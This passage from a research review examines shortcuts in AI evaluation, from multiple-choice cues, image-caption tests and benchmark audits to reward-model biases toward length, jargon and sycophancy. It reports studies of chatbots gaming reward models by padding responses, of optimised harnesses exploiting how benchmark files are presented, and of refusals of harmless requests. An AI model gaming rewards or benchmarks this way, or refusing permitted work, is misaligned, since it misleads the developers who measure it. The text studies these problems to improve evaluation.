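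Better-written options can sometimes remove a particular shortcut. One ARC question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which was wrong. The replacement follows the rule that options should be similar in kind, but this is only one question.

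Repairs can also introduce new faults. According to Balepur and colleagues, the model-written distractors in MMLU-Pro lowered accuracy as intended, but some were implausible and some questions ended up with more than one right answer. The rules can also conflict with other remedies, since educators advise against "none of the above", the option Raman and colleagues used to make elimination less reliable.

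A second remedy is to remove the options. In *answer matching*, a model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues compared answer matching with other methods on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. A program can reliably grade free-form answers to these problems, so they measured each method's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

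| Method | Agreement (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Free answer, DeepSeek-V3 compares it with the reference | 0.98 |
| Free answer, a much smaller model compares it with the reference | 0.97 |
| Free answer, DeepSeek-V3 judges it without a reference | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as right or wrong | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option the model considers likeliest after seeing only the question | 0.07 |

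The low figure for multiple choice means that choosing the right option was a poor guide to whether the model could produce the answer itself, not that anyone marked the answers incorrectly. In most of the disagreements, the model chose correctly but could not write a correct answer.

Chandak and colleagues also had people grade free-form answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When recent models graded answers by comparing them with a reference answer, their grades matched the human graders' about as closely as the human graders' matched each other. Removing the options from GPQA-Diamond lowered accuracy by more than 20 points across models and changed the ranking of some models.

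Answer matching removes the options and every cue in them, but many questions don't work without options. "Which of these is a mammal?" would have thousands of correct answers. Keeping only specific questions with a single right answer removed more than half of the data and skewed the rest towards science and mathematics. The method also doesn't suit tasks such as translation, where many different answers are good. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could raise its score by giving vague or multiple answers.

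A third approach keeps the options and studies which wrong ones models prefer. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, adapted a statistical model from human testing called the nominal response model. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each option two numbers, *a* and *c*. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(*a*θ + *c*)

*c* sets how attractive the option is to a test-taker of average ability, and *a* sets how its appeal changes with ability. Suppose a question has three options, all with *c* = 0. The right answer has *a* = 1, a plausible distractor has *a* = 0 and a poor distractor has *a* = −1. A test-taker with θ = 2 chooses them with probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. For a test-taker with θ = −2, the first and last probabilities swap. Someone who chooses the plausible distractor is therefore probably more able than someone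 who chooses the poor one, although ordinary scoring gives both zero.

Fei and colleagues added terms for a model's confidence, its preference for certain answer positions such as "A", and its habits when a question is too hard. They fitted the result to the answers of 189 language models to 31,554 questions. Recording which wrong option a model chose roughly doubled the information each question gave about its ability. Ranking the models by their wrong answers alone produced almost the same order as using all the answers (a correlation of 0.943). A set of 41 questions also largely preserved the full ranking.

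These statistics can help test-makers find distractors that no one chooses, but they do not remove shortcuts. If stronger models are also better at using cues in the options, the statistical model will count that skill as part of their ability. Fei and colleagues prevented the models from reasoning before answering, so their results do not cover the behaviour that Raman and colleagues found most exploitative. Of the three remedies, only answer matching completely rules out shortcuts in the options, and it does so by limiting which questions a test can include.

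### Distractor documents

A search task can have distractors even without a list of options. To find a figure in a collection of files, a system has to tell the documents that contain it from those that don't. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies shortcuts in such tasks, using systems that combine a language model with a *harness*, the program that controls the model's instructions, searches and tools. Developers can improve a harness automatically by having another model edit it and keeping the edits that raise a benchmark score. Those edits may exploit the way the benchmark presents its files.

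To test this, Zhu and colleagues built Syn-Ledger, a set of 320 arithmetic tasks about invented financial records. Each task has 12 documents. Two contain the amounts needed for the answer, and the other ten are distractors, such as records for the wrong organisation or period, or records that were later cancelled. The system can make only six calls to open files, and each call shows half a document, so it has to choose carefully.

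The researchers varied five features unrelated to a document's content: its filename, its folder depth, its rank in broad searches, the position of the key records and the file format. Each has a favourable version, such as a short filename or a shallow folder. In the standard version of the benchmark, for each feature, seven-eighths of the evidence documents have the favourable version, compared with half of the distractors. A document with a short filename therefore contains evidence about 26% of the time, compared with about 5% for one with a long filename.

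In the balanced version, one evidence document and five distractors share the same combination of features, and the other evidence document and the other five distractors have the opposite value for each feature. Every 32 tasks cycle through all 32 possible combinations. Neither a single feature nor any combination of them then shows whether a document contains evidence. However, a system that has found one evidence document could still use that document's features to narrow the search for the other from 11 documents to six.

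The table shows accuracy on 208 tasks that played no part in improving the harnesses.

| Harness | Standard version | Balanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Before any optimisation | 81.9% | 15.2% |
| HarnessEvolve, optimised on the standard version | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| CHASE, optimised to withstand changes in presentation | 87.2% | 38.3% |
| Selected by its score on the balanced version | 83.0% | 32.7% |

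Even the original harness lost 67 points, although no one had optimised it for this benchmark. This suggests the system already relied heavily on the order and appearance of the files. But the balanced version is also harder for a system that ignores these features. Every balanced task has one evidence document that ranks low in broad searches and one whose key records appear only after a second call to open the file, so a careful system might run out of calls.

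Comparing each harness with the original partly controls for this difficulty. HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points in the standard version but only 3.0 in the balanced one. Testing on new tasks could not have revealed the problem, because those tasks presented their files the same way.

Zhu and colleagues propose CHASE, which adds a second model that searches for ways to change how tasks are presented without changing the tasks themselves. If a change removes too much of a harness's improvement, and fresh tasks confirm the effect, later harnesses must also keep their gains under that change. On Syn-Ledger, the CHASE harness gained 5.3 points in the standard version and 23.1 in the balanced one, even though CHASE had no access to the balanced version.

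The evidence from real benchmarks is weaker. On 21 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a change in formatting reduced HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.6 to 3.8 points and CHASE's from 11.4 to 10.5, but with so few tasks these figures are very uncertain. On 76 questions about US Treasury documents, the two methods' scores were too close to tell apart, with or without a change in the format of the search results.

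## Image captions and deliberately wrong captions

In *visual question answering*, a model gives a short answer to a question about a photograph, such as "What sport is this?" The task should require both the photograph and the question, but on some datasets a model can do well without the photograph. Tests in which a model chooses the caption that describes a picture have a similar problem. Researchers have responded to both problems by adding alternatives that closely resemble the correct item.

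### The same question with a second photograph

VQA, the first large dataset of questions about images, has about 614,000 questions on 204,000 images. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". The question writers could also see the photographs, so they rarely asked whether there was a clock tower in a picture unless there was one. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy.

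To solve this, the same question needs different answers for different pictures. Making all answers equally common across the dataset would not be enough, because the opening words of a question would still point to a particular answer. In *Yin and Yang* (2015), workers slightly changed clipart scenes to flip the answer to a yes/no question. Photographs are much harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues searched for existing ones. They showed workers a question, its answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original. The workers had to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph.

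A model that sees only the question can be right about at most one photograph in such a pair. But the balancing was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers could not find a suitable photograph, for example one with a banana that wasn't yellow. For about 9%, the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as for the original.

The table shows accuracy on the original dataset and the balanced one, VQA v2. The first two models have similar designs, but the first receives no image. The third, MCB, won a 2016 competition on the original dataset.

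| Training data | Test data | Question only | Question and image | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 48.2% | 54.4% | 60.4% |
| Original | Balanced | 41.4% | 47.6% | 54.2% |
| Balanced, same size | Balanced | 41.5% | 49.2% | 56.1% |
| Balanced, twice the size | Balanced | 43.0% | 51.6% | 59.1% |

The question-only model lost 6.8 points on the balanced test because the questions had become less informative. The other models lost about as much, but their losses are harder to interpret because the new test also requires finer visual distinctions between paired photographs that look alike.

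The third row is better evidence that the alternatives changed what models learned. Balanced training data of the same size raised the accuracy of the model given the image by 1.7 points but barely affected the question-only model. Another model, HieCoAtt, also became better at telling the paired photographs apart. The share of pairs for which it gave the same answer twice fell from 59.9% to 49.4%, though the share for which it gave two correct answers rose only from 13.5% to 17.7%.

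### Captions altered by rule

CLIP is trained to pick out an image's caption from among those of other images. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) argue that this task rarely requires attention to word order. If only one caption mentions a horse and some grass, a model can pick it without distinguishing "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". When they shuffled the words of the captions in two standard image-text matching tests, most models lost little accuracy.

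ARO tests word order directly, with more than 50,000 cases in which a program rearranges the correct caption. For a picture of a horse eating grass, a model might have to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". For a picture of a crouched cat and an open door, the program swapped the adjectives to produce "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly in 63% of relation cases and 62% of attribute cases, where guessing would give 50%. BLIP, a similar model, gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81% for the horse picture.

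In *CREPE*, Ma, Hong and colleagues (2022) altered captions in three ways: replacing a word, swapping two words and adding a negation. They tried to avoid captions that were accidentally true. If a dog is white and furry but annotators recorded only "white", replacing "white" with "furry" gives another correct caption. They therefore chose opposites of the original word or words from the same general category, such as "black" or "pink" for "white".

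Some deliberately wrong captions are so unlike anything a person would write that anyone could reject them without seeing the pictures. The altered captions in CREPE include "Olives and grape inside a plate" and "A shelf with books in something. There is no background." ARO's shuffling produced "Books the looking at people are."

### Choosing a caption without the image

In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how well such oddities reveal the correct caption. They used two text-only models, one that scores captions for plausibility and one that scores them for grammar, and took each model's highest-scoring caption as its answer. On nine of ten tasks from ARO, CREPE and a third benchmark, VL-CheckList, at least one of the two beat all 17 CLIP models tested. The table shows seven of the tasks.

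| Task | Best text-only model | Best CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 61.7% | 53.9% |
| ARO, attributes | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| ARO, word order (COCO captions) | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| CREPE, replaced words | 43.7% | 27.6% |
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.8% | 32.7% |
| CREPE, negation | 66.2% | 31.3% |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5% | 87.9% |

The lead on relations is uncertain, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported 63% for CLIP on that task. Most of the other gaps are much larger.

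These scores do not mean that CLIP was using the cues, since it would have scored higher if it had been. Training on ordinary web captions does little to teach a model to reject implausible captions such as "the grass is eating the horse". The problem is worse when developers train a model on rule-generated captions and then test it on more of them.

### Fluent alternatives

For their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write the wrong captions. It replaced, swapped or added an object or a description, or replaced a relation. They told it to make each new caption grammatical and sensible. For the caption "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant", a rule-based program had produced "A fence standing behind a woman looking at an elephant." ChatGPT wrote "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman." The researchers then checked the new captions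 against the pictures and removed any that were true. They left out shuffled captions, which are rarely fluent, and negated ones, which a model could recognise by the word "no" or "not".

A human judge compared 100 rule-made captions of each kind with ChatGPT's versions. For swaps, the judge thought ChatGPT's caption made more sense in 68 cases and the rule-made one in 4, with 28 ties. The difference was smaller for replacements, with 29 cases for ChatGPT, 11 for the rules and 60 ties.

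The researchers then balanced whatever cues remained. For each item, they subtracted the wrong caption's plausibility score from the correct one's, and did the same for grammar. They sorted the items into a grid by these two differences. Each cell has an opposite cell, in which both differences have the reverse sign. If the correct caption is more plausible and more grammatical by certain amounts in 30 items, and the wrong caption is better by the same amounts in 10, the program keeps all 10 and a random 10 of the 30.

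On the final 7,512 items, both text-only models scored between 49% and 50%, which is chance. People scored 97% to 100% on each of the seven kinds of alteration. The best CLIP model for each kind scored 96.9% on replaced objects, nearly matching people, but only 67.5% on swapped objects and 74.9% on swapped attributes.

Fluent wrong captions did not make every task harder. Hsieh and colleagues also used rules to generate a test from the same photograph collection, COCO, with two captions per item. A standard CLIP model was 71.6% accurate on the rule-generated swaps and 63.3% accurate on SugarCrepe's. But on replacements, it was 75.7% accurate with the rule-generated captions and 80.8% accurate with ChatGPT's. The instructions to ChatGPT for replacements called for a scene as different as possible from the original, which may have made some of the wrong captions easier to reject.

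The balancing also covers only the two properties the researchers measured. People wrote the original captions and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones, so a classifier trained on the captions alone might still distinguish them by style, as classifiers did with the endings in HellaSwag. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that other cues may remain.

### Fine-tuning on wrong captions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues had also trained CLIP on altered captions, in a method called *NegCLIP*. For every caption in a training batch, a program makes a wrong version by swapping nouns, verb phrases or other parts. A batch of *N* images then has 2*N* captions, and the model must pick out each image's own caption from all of them. The method also adds photographs similar to those in the batch, so the model must make finer visual distinctions.

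Fine-tuning CLIP in this way raised its accuracy from 63% to 81% on ARO's relations test, from 62% to 71% on ARO's attributes test, and from 46% to 86% on the COCO word-order test. Performance on ordinary tasks, such as classifying photographs, hardly changed. But much the same kind of rule produced the training and test captions, so the model could have improved by learning to recognise altered text.

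Hsieh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the same CLIP model on COCO with different kinds of wrong captions and comparing each version with one fine-tuned on COCO without wrong captions. The table shows accuracy on the rule-made test that uses the same kind of wrong caption and on the closest part of SugarCrepe.

| Wrong captions in training | Rule-made test, without → with | SugarCrepe, without → with |
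|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 77.1% → 94.5% | 84.8% → 88.3% |
| Swapped words | 68.8% → 94.5% | 70.8% → 76.2% |
| Negation | 61.2% → 99.5% | 85.6% → 85.8% |

About a fifth of the gain remained for replaced and swapped words. The smaller gain on swaps can't be due to a lack of room for improvement, since people scored 99.5% on SugarCrepe's version. Almost none of the gain remained for negation, but this comparison is weaker because SugarCrepe has no negated captions, and its closest test uses captions with something added.

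Other results support the idea that the model had learned to reject negation itself. Training on negated captions barely changed accuracy on captions whose words had been swapped or shuffled by rule. A model would behave this way if it treated "no" and "not" as signs of a wrong caption, much as models trained on SNLI could associate those words with contradiction.

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that NegCLIP mostly learned the quirks of rule-generated captions. Hard negatives can force a model to learn a new feature, as in the experiments on synthetic images, but here the easiest new feature was apparently in the text alone. A more direct check would be whether the fine-tuned models still prefer the correct caption when the picture is blank. Some of the improvement did carry over to other kinds of alteration, since training on replaced words raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps by 4.1 points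 and on its additions by 4.6.

### Training on the test set

The two text-only models could detect only the cues they were designed to measure. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader audit that designers can run before releasing a test. It looks for any pattern in the text that predicts the answers.

The designers split the test questions at random into five parts. They fine-tune a language model on the questions and answers in four parts, without the images, and have it answer the fifth. They do this five times, leaving out a different part each time, so every prediction comes from a model that did not train on that question. The probability the model assigns to the right answer is the question's *bias score*. A high score means a model can probably answer the question from its text and patterns in the rest of the test.

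Brown and colleagues used the language model Qwen2.5-7B to apply this audit to four benchmarks. CV-Bench and MMMU contain questions about images, and VSI-Bench and VideoMME contain questions about videos. The table shows the model's accuracy without visual input.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 40.1% | 73.4% |
| VSI-Bench | 25.0% | 56.4% |
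| MMMU | 34.9% | 43.5% |
| VideoMME | 35.3% | 41.7% |

The first two benchmarks generate questions from templates, which may explain why their gains were so much larger. A model could get part of this gain by always giving the most common answer, which would score 43.1% on CV-Bench and 34.0% on VSI-Bench. The rest requires more specific patterns, such as "keyboard" being the right answer every time it was an option in CV-Bench's questions about depth.

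A second version of the audit replaces the language model with a *random forest*, a simpler classifier that uses hand-chosen features and can show which cue matters. On VSI-Bench's object-size questions, the random forest relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object. Dishwashers in the dataset had an average longest side of 90 centimetres and varied by only about 3 centimetres, so a model could answer without visual input.

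To test whether video models would learn such patterns, Brown and colleagues fine-tuned one on 10,000 new questions made the same way as VSI-Bench's. Its accuracy on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement could be achieved without the video.

They then removed questions from VSI-Bench in small batches, starting with those that had high bias scores. They recalculated the scores after each batch, because removing questions changes which patterns predict the remaining answers. Without this step, the procedure could weaken one shortcut and strengthen another, as some training methods did on UrbanCars. In total, they removed 937 of the 3,056 questions.

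| Video model | Original, with video | Original, without | Reduced, with video | Reduced, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7% | 25.9% | 31.3% | 20.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1% | 44.7% | 48.7% | 32.0% |

Accuracy without the video fell, as expected, because the procedure removed questions that a model could answer without it. The gap between accuracy with and without the video is more informative, and for the fine-tuned model it widened from 12.4 to 16.6 points. If the scores are plain averages over questions, the fine-tuned model must have scored about 76% on the removed questions with the video and 73% without it. Fine-tuning still raised accuracy without the video by 11.7 points on the reduced version, so shortcuts remain in it.

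### Guessable questions and world knowledge

Some of the removed questions can be guessed because many objects have predictable sizes. Most refrigerators are between 150 and 180 centimetres tall, and it is sensible to use that fact when judging the height of one in a photograph. Removing such questions leaves a test with a larger share of objects whose size is unusual or variable. A model that combines good background knowledge with evidence from the image may then do worse on the test than in an ordinary kitchen.

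Brown and colleagues accept that this knowledge is genuine but argue that its origin doesn't matter. If a test is supposed to measure visual understanding, they count any pattern that makes the image unnecessary as a shortcut. This is reasonable for a test of whether a model can measure objects by sight, but less so for a test of how useful the model would be in a home. Schwartz and Stanovsky made a similar point about text when they defended sensible defaults against perfect balancing.

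VQA v2 uses a less drastic remedy, which keeps the guessable question and adds a picture for which the guess is wrong. A model can then use its knowledge but must also check the picture. However, workers could not find such pictures for many questions, and a green banana would not be typical of bananas in general. Designers could instead keep every question and report accuracy with and without the image.

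Several papers also suggest caution about removing questions on the basis of text-only results. *EvaOmni* (2026), a benchmark for models that process video and sound, treats repeated success without the full input as a warning that a question may be flawed, not as proof. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a more detailed check that tests each question with everything present, without its image, without its wording, and with only the answer options.

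Comparing a model's accuracy with different inputs can show where it gets its information. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), models scored roughly 45 to 55 percentage points above chance with all the inputs, 9 to 23 points above with all the text but no images or sound, and 5 points above with only the answer options. Most of the above-chance accuracy without images or sound therefore depended on text outside the options, where both shortcuts and real knowledge can help.

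*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) examined MMStar, whose makers had already removed questions that language models could answer without the image. On 303 of its 1,500 questions, or 20.2%, three models had the same average accuracy with and without the image. To estimate how many of these ties would occur by chance, the researchers shuffled the no-image results among the questions and counted again. The shuffled results tied on 17.0% of questions, so the observed rate was 3.2 percentage points above chance. This excess was largest in mathematics and in science and technology, where background knowledge is most likely to help, but the audit could not confirm that background knowledge caused it.

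Only 26 of the 303 questions were answered correctly by all three models without the image. On 164 questions, every model was wrong both with and without it. Removing every question on which the image made no difference would therefore discard many that were too hard for these models.

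## Reward models and pairs of preferred and rejected responses

In the caption tests, a model picks the better of two texts for the same picture. Chatbot developers use a similar comparison in training. They collect pairs of responses to the same request, with one marked as preferred, and train a *reward model* to give the preferred response a higher score. They then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score well. If the reward model gives longer responses higher scores, the chatbot can raise its score by padding its responses.

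### The pairwise loss

The standard loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

Here *r* is the reward model's score, and σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)) converts a difference in scores into the probability that the chosen response is better. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response is 2 points ahead, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

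Training on a pair depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features such as accuracy, politeness and length. A pair then changes each feature's weight in proportion to how much the two responses differ on that feature. If they are equally polite, the pair gives no direct signal about politeness. Features in a neural network are less separate, so a change made for one can affect another. Even so, anything that adds the same amount to both scores still cancels out.

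A reward model learns from the differences between the two responses in a pair, so the rejected response determines what the model can learn. If the preferred response is a short, polite and accurate answer about a medicine, pairing it with a short, polite answer that is wrong trains the model to prefer accuracy, while pairing it with a polite, accurate answer that rambles trains it to prefer brevity.

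Reward models learn very little from some real pairs. Skywork-Reward-Preference is a public collection of about 77,000 pairs that developers have used to train many reward models. About 30% of the pairs come from one part of the collection, in which the chosen responses came from a model trained to follow instructions and the rejected ones from a model without that training. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) shows a mathematics problem from this part whose rejected answer begins with nothing but stray formatting markers, so a reward model can reject it without knowing any mathematics.

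### When 70% of the preferred responses are longer

Suppose the preferred response is the longer one in 70% of pairs, and a reward model can see only which response is longer. If it gives the longer response a bonus *w*, its average loss is

−0.7 log σ(*w*) − 0.3 log σ(−*w*)

Suppose the longer response is preferred in 70% of pairs, and a reward model scores responses only by giving the longer one a bonus of *w*. The average loss is lowest when σ(*w*) = 0.7, so *w* = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This bonus reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.61. If the developers kept the preferred responses but chose new rejected ones so that the longer response won half the time, the best bonus would be zero.

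A bonus of 0.85 corresponds to a preference for the longer response 70% of the time, but it ranks the longer response first in every pair whose responses are otherwise equal. A mild imbalance in the data can therefore become a consistent preference.

Now suppose the reward model can also estimate which response is more accurate. If this estimate agrees with the label in 80% of pairs, and the two cues' errors are independent, accuracy gets a weight of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A short accurate response then scores higher than a long inaccurate one. If accuracy is hard to judge and the estimate agrees with the label in only 65% of pairs, its weight is 0.62, and the longer response scores higher whenever the two cues conflict.

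Imbalances in real datasets are often smaller than 70%. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the longer response was preferred 56% to 63% of the time in public preference datasets.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

In ordinary data, a longer response may also be more accurate, so a correlation between length and score does not show whether a reward model uses length or accuracy. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of responses to separate such features. They tested length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness.

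For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions. It then rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, for example by making it longer while changing nothing else, and rewrote the result to weaken the feature again. The test compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original answer, so any general effect of rewriting should appear in both.

Three people compared the responses in each pair, and the researchers took the majority view. For vagueness, where the questions needed expert knowledge, the three judges were the researchers themselves. Two measures summarise the results:

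- *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature.
- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the human majority.

A high skew is not necessarily a fault, because people may share the preference. Four reward models trained on the Skywork data preferred the more structured response in 89.5% of pairs on average, but people preferred it about as often. The models preferred the longer response in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the response with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. If the models and people had chosen independently at those rates, they would have disagreed about jargon 48.5% of the time. The models' miscalibration, the rate at which they disagreed with people, was above 50% for jargon, so their choices gave almost no information about what people preferred.

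Some of the disagreement about length arises because the people disagreed with each other. A majority favored one response in 89 of the 100 length pairs, but the reported rate of agreement implies that the choice was unanimous in only 14 of those. Even a very good reward model would often disagree with majorities this narrow.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. These results fit the idea that models amplify small imbalances, as in the 70% example. But nobody retrained the models on data without the imbalances, so the comparison does not establish that the imbalances caused the bias.

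The researchers did show that training on new pairs can change the preference. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For two of the features, they also added some ordinary pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

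| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The models' preference for each of the five features weakened, but they clearly moved closer to people's judgements only for vagueness and jargon. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

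In the added pairs, the response with the feature is always the rejected one, which is itself an imbalance. The models' preference for structure already matched people's, and their preference for sycophancy was slightly below people's, so lowering either could only move the models further from people. The gains on jargon and vagueness may also be somewhat inflated. GPT-4o followed the same rewriting instructions for the training pairs and the test pairs, so a model could have learned to recognise the style those instructions produce.

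### Easy, normal and hard pairs

RM-Bench, a 2024 test of reward models, varies style while holding content fixed. It has 1,327 requests about general chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right and a wrong response. A language model rewrote the responses so that each exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings, lists and other formatting. Combining every style of the right response with every style of the wrong one gives nine pairs per request.

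| Difficulty | The wrong response, compared with the right one |
|---|---|
| Easy | Shorter or less formatted |
| Normal | In the same style |
| Hard | Longer or more formatted |

A reward model that ignores style should do equally well on easy, normal and hard pairs. Suppose instead that a model scores the right response 0.5 points higher on content on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and adds 0.7 points for the more elaborate style. It will be right on 88% of easy pairs, 69% of normal pairs and 42% of hard pairs. If the style bonus falls to 0.2, the figures become 76%, 69% and 62%. Easy accuracy falls and hard accuracy rises because the bonus goes to the right response in easy pairs and to the wrong one in hard pairs. Accuracy on normal pairs depends only on how well the model judges content.

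Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench to decide how much weight each Skywork pair should have in training. They first trained a reward model, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, on the unmodified data. They then made many small random changes to its parameters, keeping it close to the trained solution, and recorded how each change affected the loss on every training pair and at each RM-Bench difficulty. From these records, they calculated the covariance between the loss on each pair and the loss on hard items. If changes that improve the model on a pair also tend to improve it on hard items, giving that pair more weight should help on hard items.

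From these covariances they calculated the smallest change in the weights that should raise the loss on easy items and lower it on normal and hard ones, then trained a new model with the new weights. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the pairs whose weights became negative, about 5% of the total. The theory guarantees the result only for very small changes in the weights, and these were large, so the evidence that the method works comes from the measured scores.

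For comparison, they also trained a model with weights based only on the difference in word count. They ran this baseline once, so the table gives single-run figures for all three models next to the five-run averages.

| Training weights | Runs | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 5 | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted | 5 | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
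| Unmodified | 1 | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Reweighted | 1 | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 1 | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The reweighted model gained 14 points on hard items and lost 14 on easy ones. The normal score fell slightly, so the model relied less on style but did not become better at judging content. Accuracy on hard chat items rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, while accuracy on hard code items stayed at about 29%.

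The length-only model did better on hard items than on easy ones, which means it had learned to prefer the plainer response. It also did much worse on RewardBench 2, a separate test. However, this baseline corrected for length very severely, so the comparison rules out only a crude imitation of the main method. The baseline's weights fell with length about 19 times as steeply as the trend in the main method's weights, enough to make many of the baseline's weights negative. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned length correction might do well.

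The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither is a fully independent test. The same weights also raised hard accuracy in other sizes of Gemma 2, by 16.0 points in a smaller model and 13.6 in a larger one. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is from another family, the gain was only 2.8 points.

A much larger set of pairs can improve all three scores at once. A later Skywork reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, used 26 million pairs selected with help from people and language models. It scored 97.0% on easy items, 95.0% on normal ones and 86.5% on hard ones, compared with 70.5%, 74.2% and 49.3% for its predecessor. The amount of data changed along with its quality, so the improvement can't be credited to better alternatives alone.

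### When the longer response is better

A longer response is sometimes better because it includes a necessary step or a warning, so removing the link between length and preference can also remove real information about quality. Critics of perfect balance have made a similar argument about text classification.

For example, the reweighting study used a part of RM-Bench with requests that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response answers the question and the wrong one refuses. Reweighting reduced accuracy on the easy items in this part from 96.3% to 52.2%.

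Wang and colleagues traced most of this loss to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a refusal at most half as long. The longer response in these pairs was better because the shorter one refused to help. Their weights averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and more than a quarter of the pairs had their labels swapped. When Wang and colleagues reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and trained again, the loss of accuracy shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the overall gain on hard items remained.

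A second version of the method set separate targets for each subject. It avoided nearly all the damage on these requests, but gained less on hard items overall (10.2 points) and lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

Some published reward models also seem to have been overcorrected for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer, a wordy correct answer and a wrong answer about as long as the concise one. A reward model may reasonably prefer the concise correct answer to the wordy one, but it should prefer each of them to the wrong answer equally often. An older model chose correctly more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer ones did so less often, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues link the newer models'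 results to training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for length, although the models differ in other ways too.

### Correcting one cue and strengthening another

Correcting a reward model for length may leave its other preferences in place. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a chatbot will then exploit those preferences instead. Similarly, classifiers trained on UrbanCars relied more on the object beside the car once the background became less useful.

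Researchers trained a small chatbot, Llama 3.2 3B, with a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every word fragment in a response. They did not change the training pairs or the reward model, so this experiment tests how the penalty affects the chatbot. The table shows averages over four runs.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length in word fragments | 204 | 170 |
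| Confidence the chatbot states in its answers (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that it states more confidence in a right answer than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the decline.

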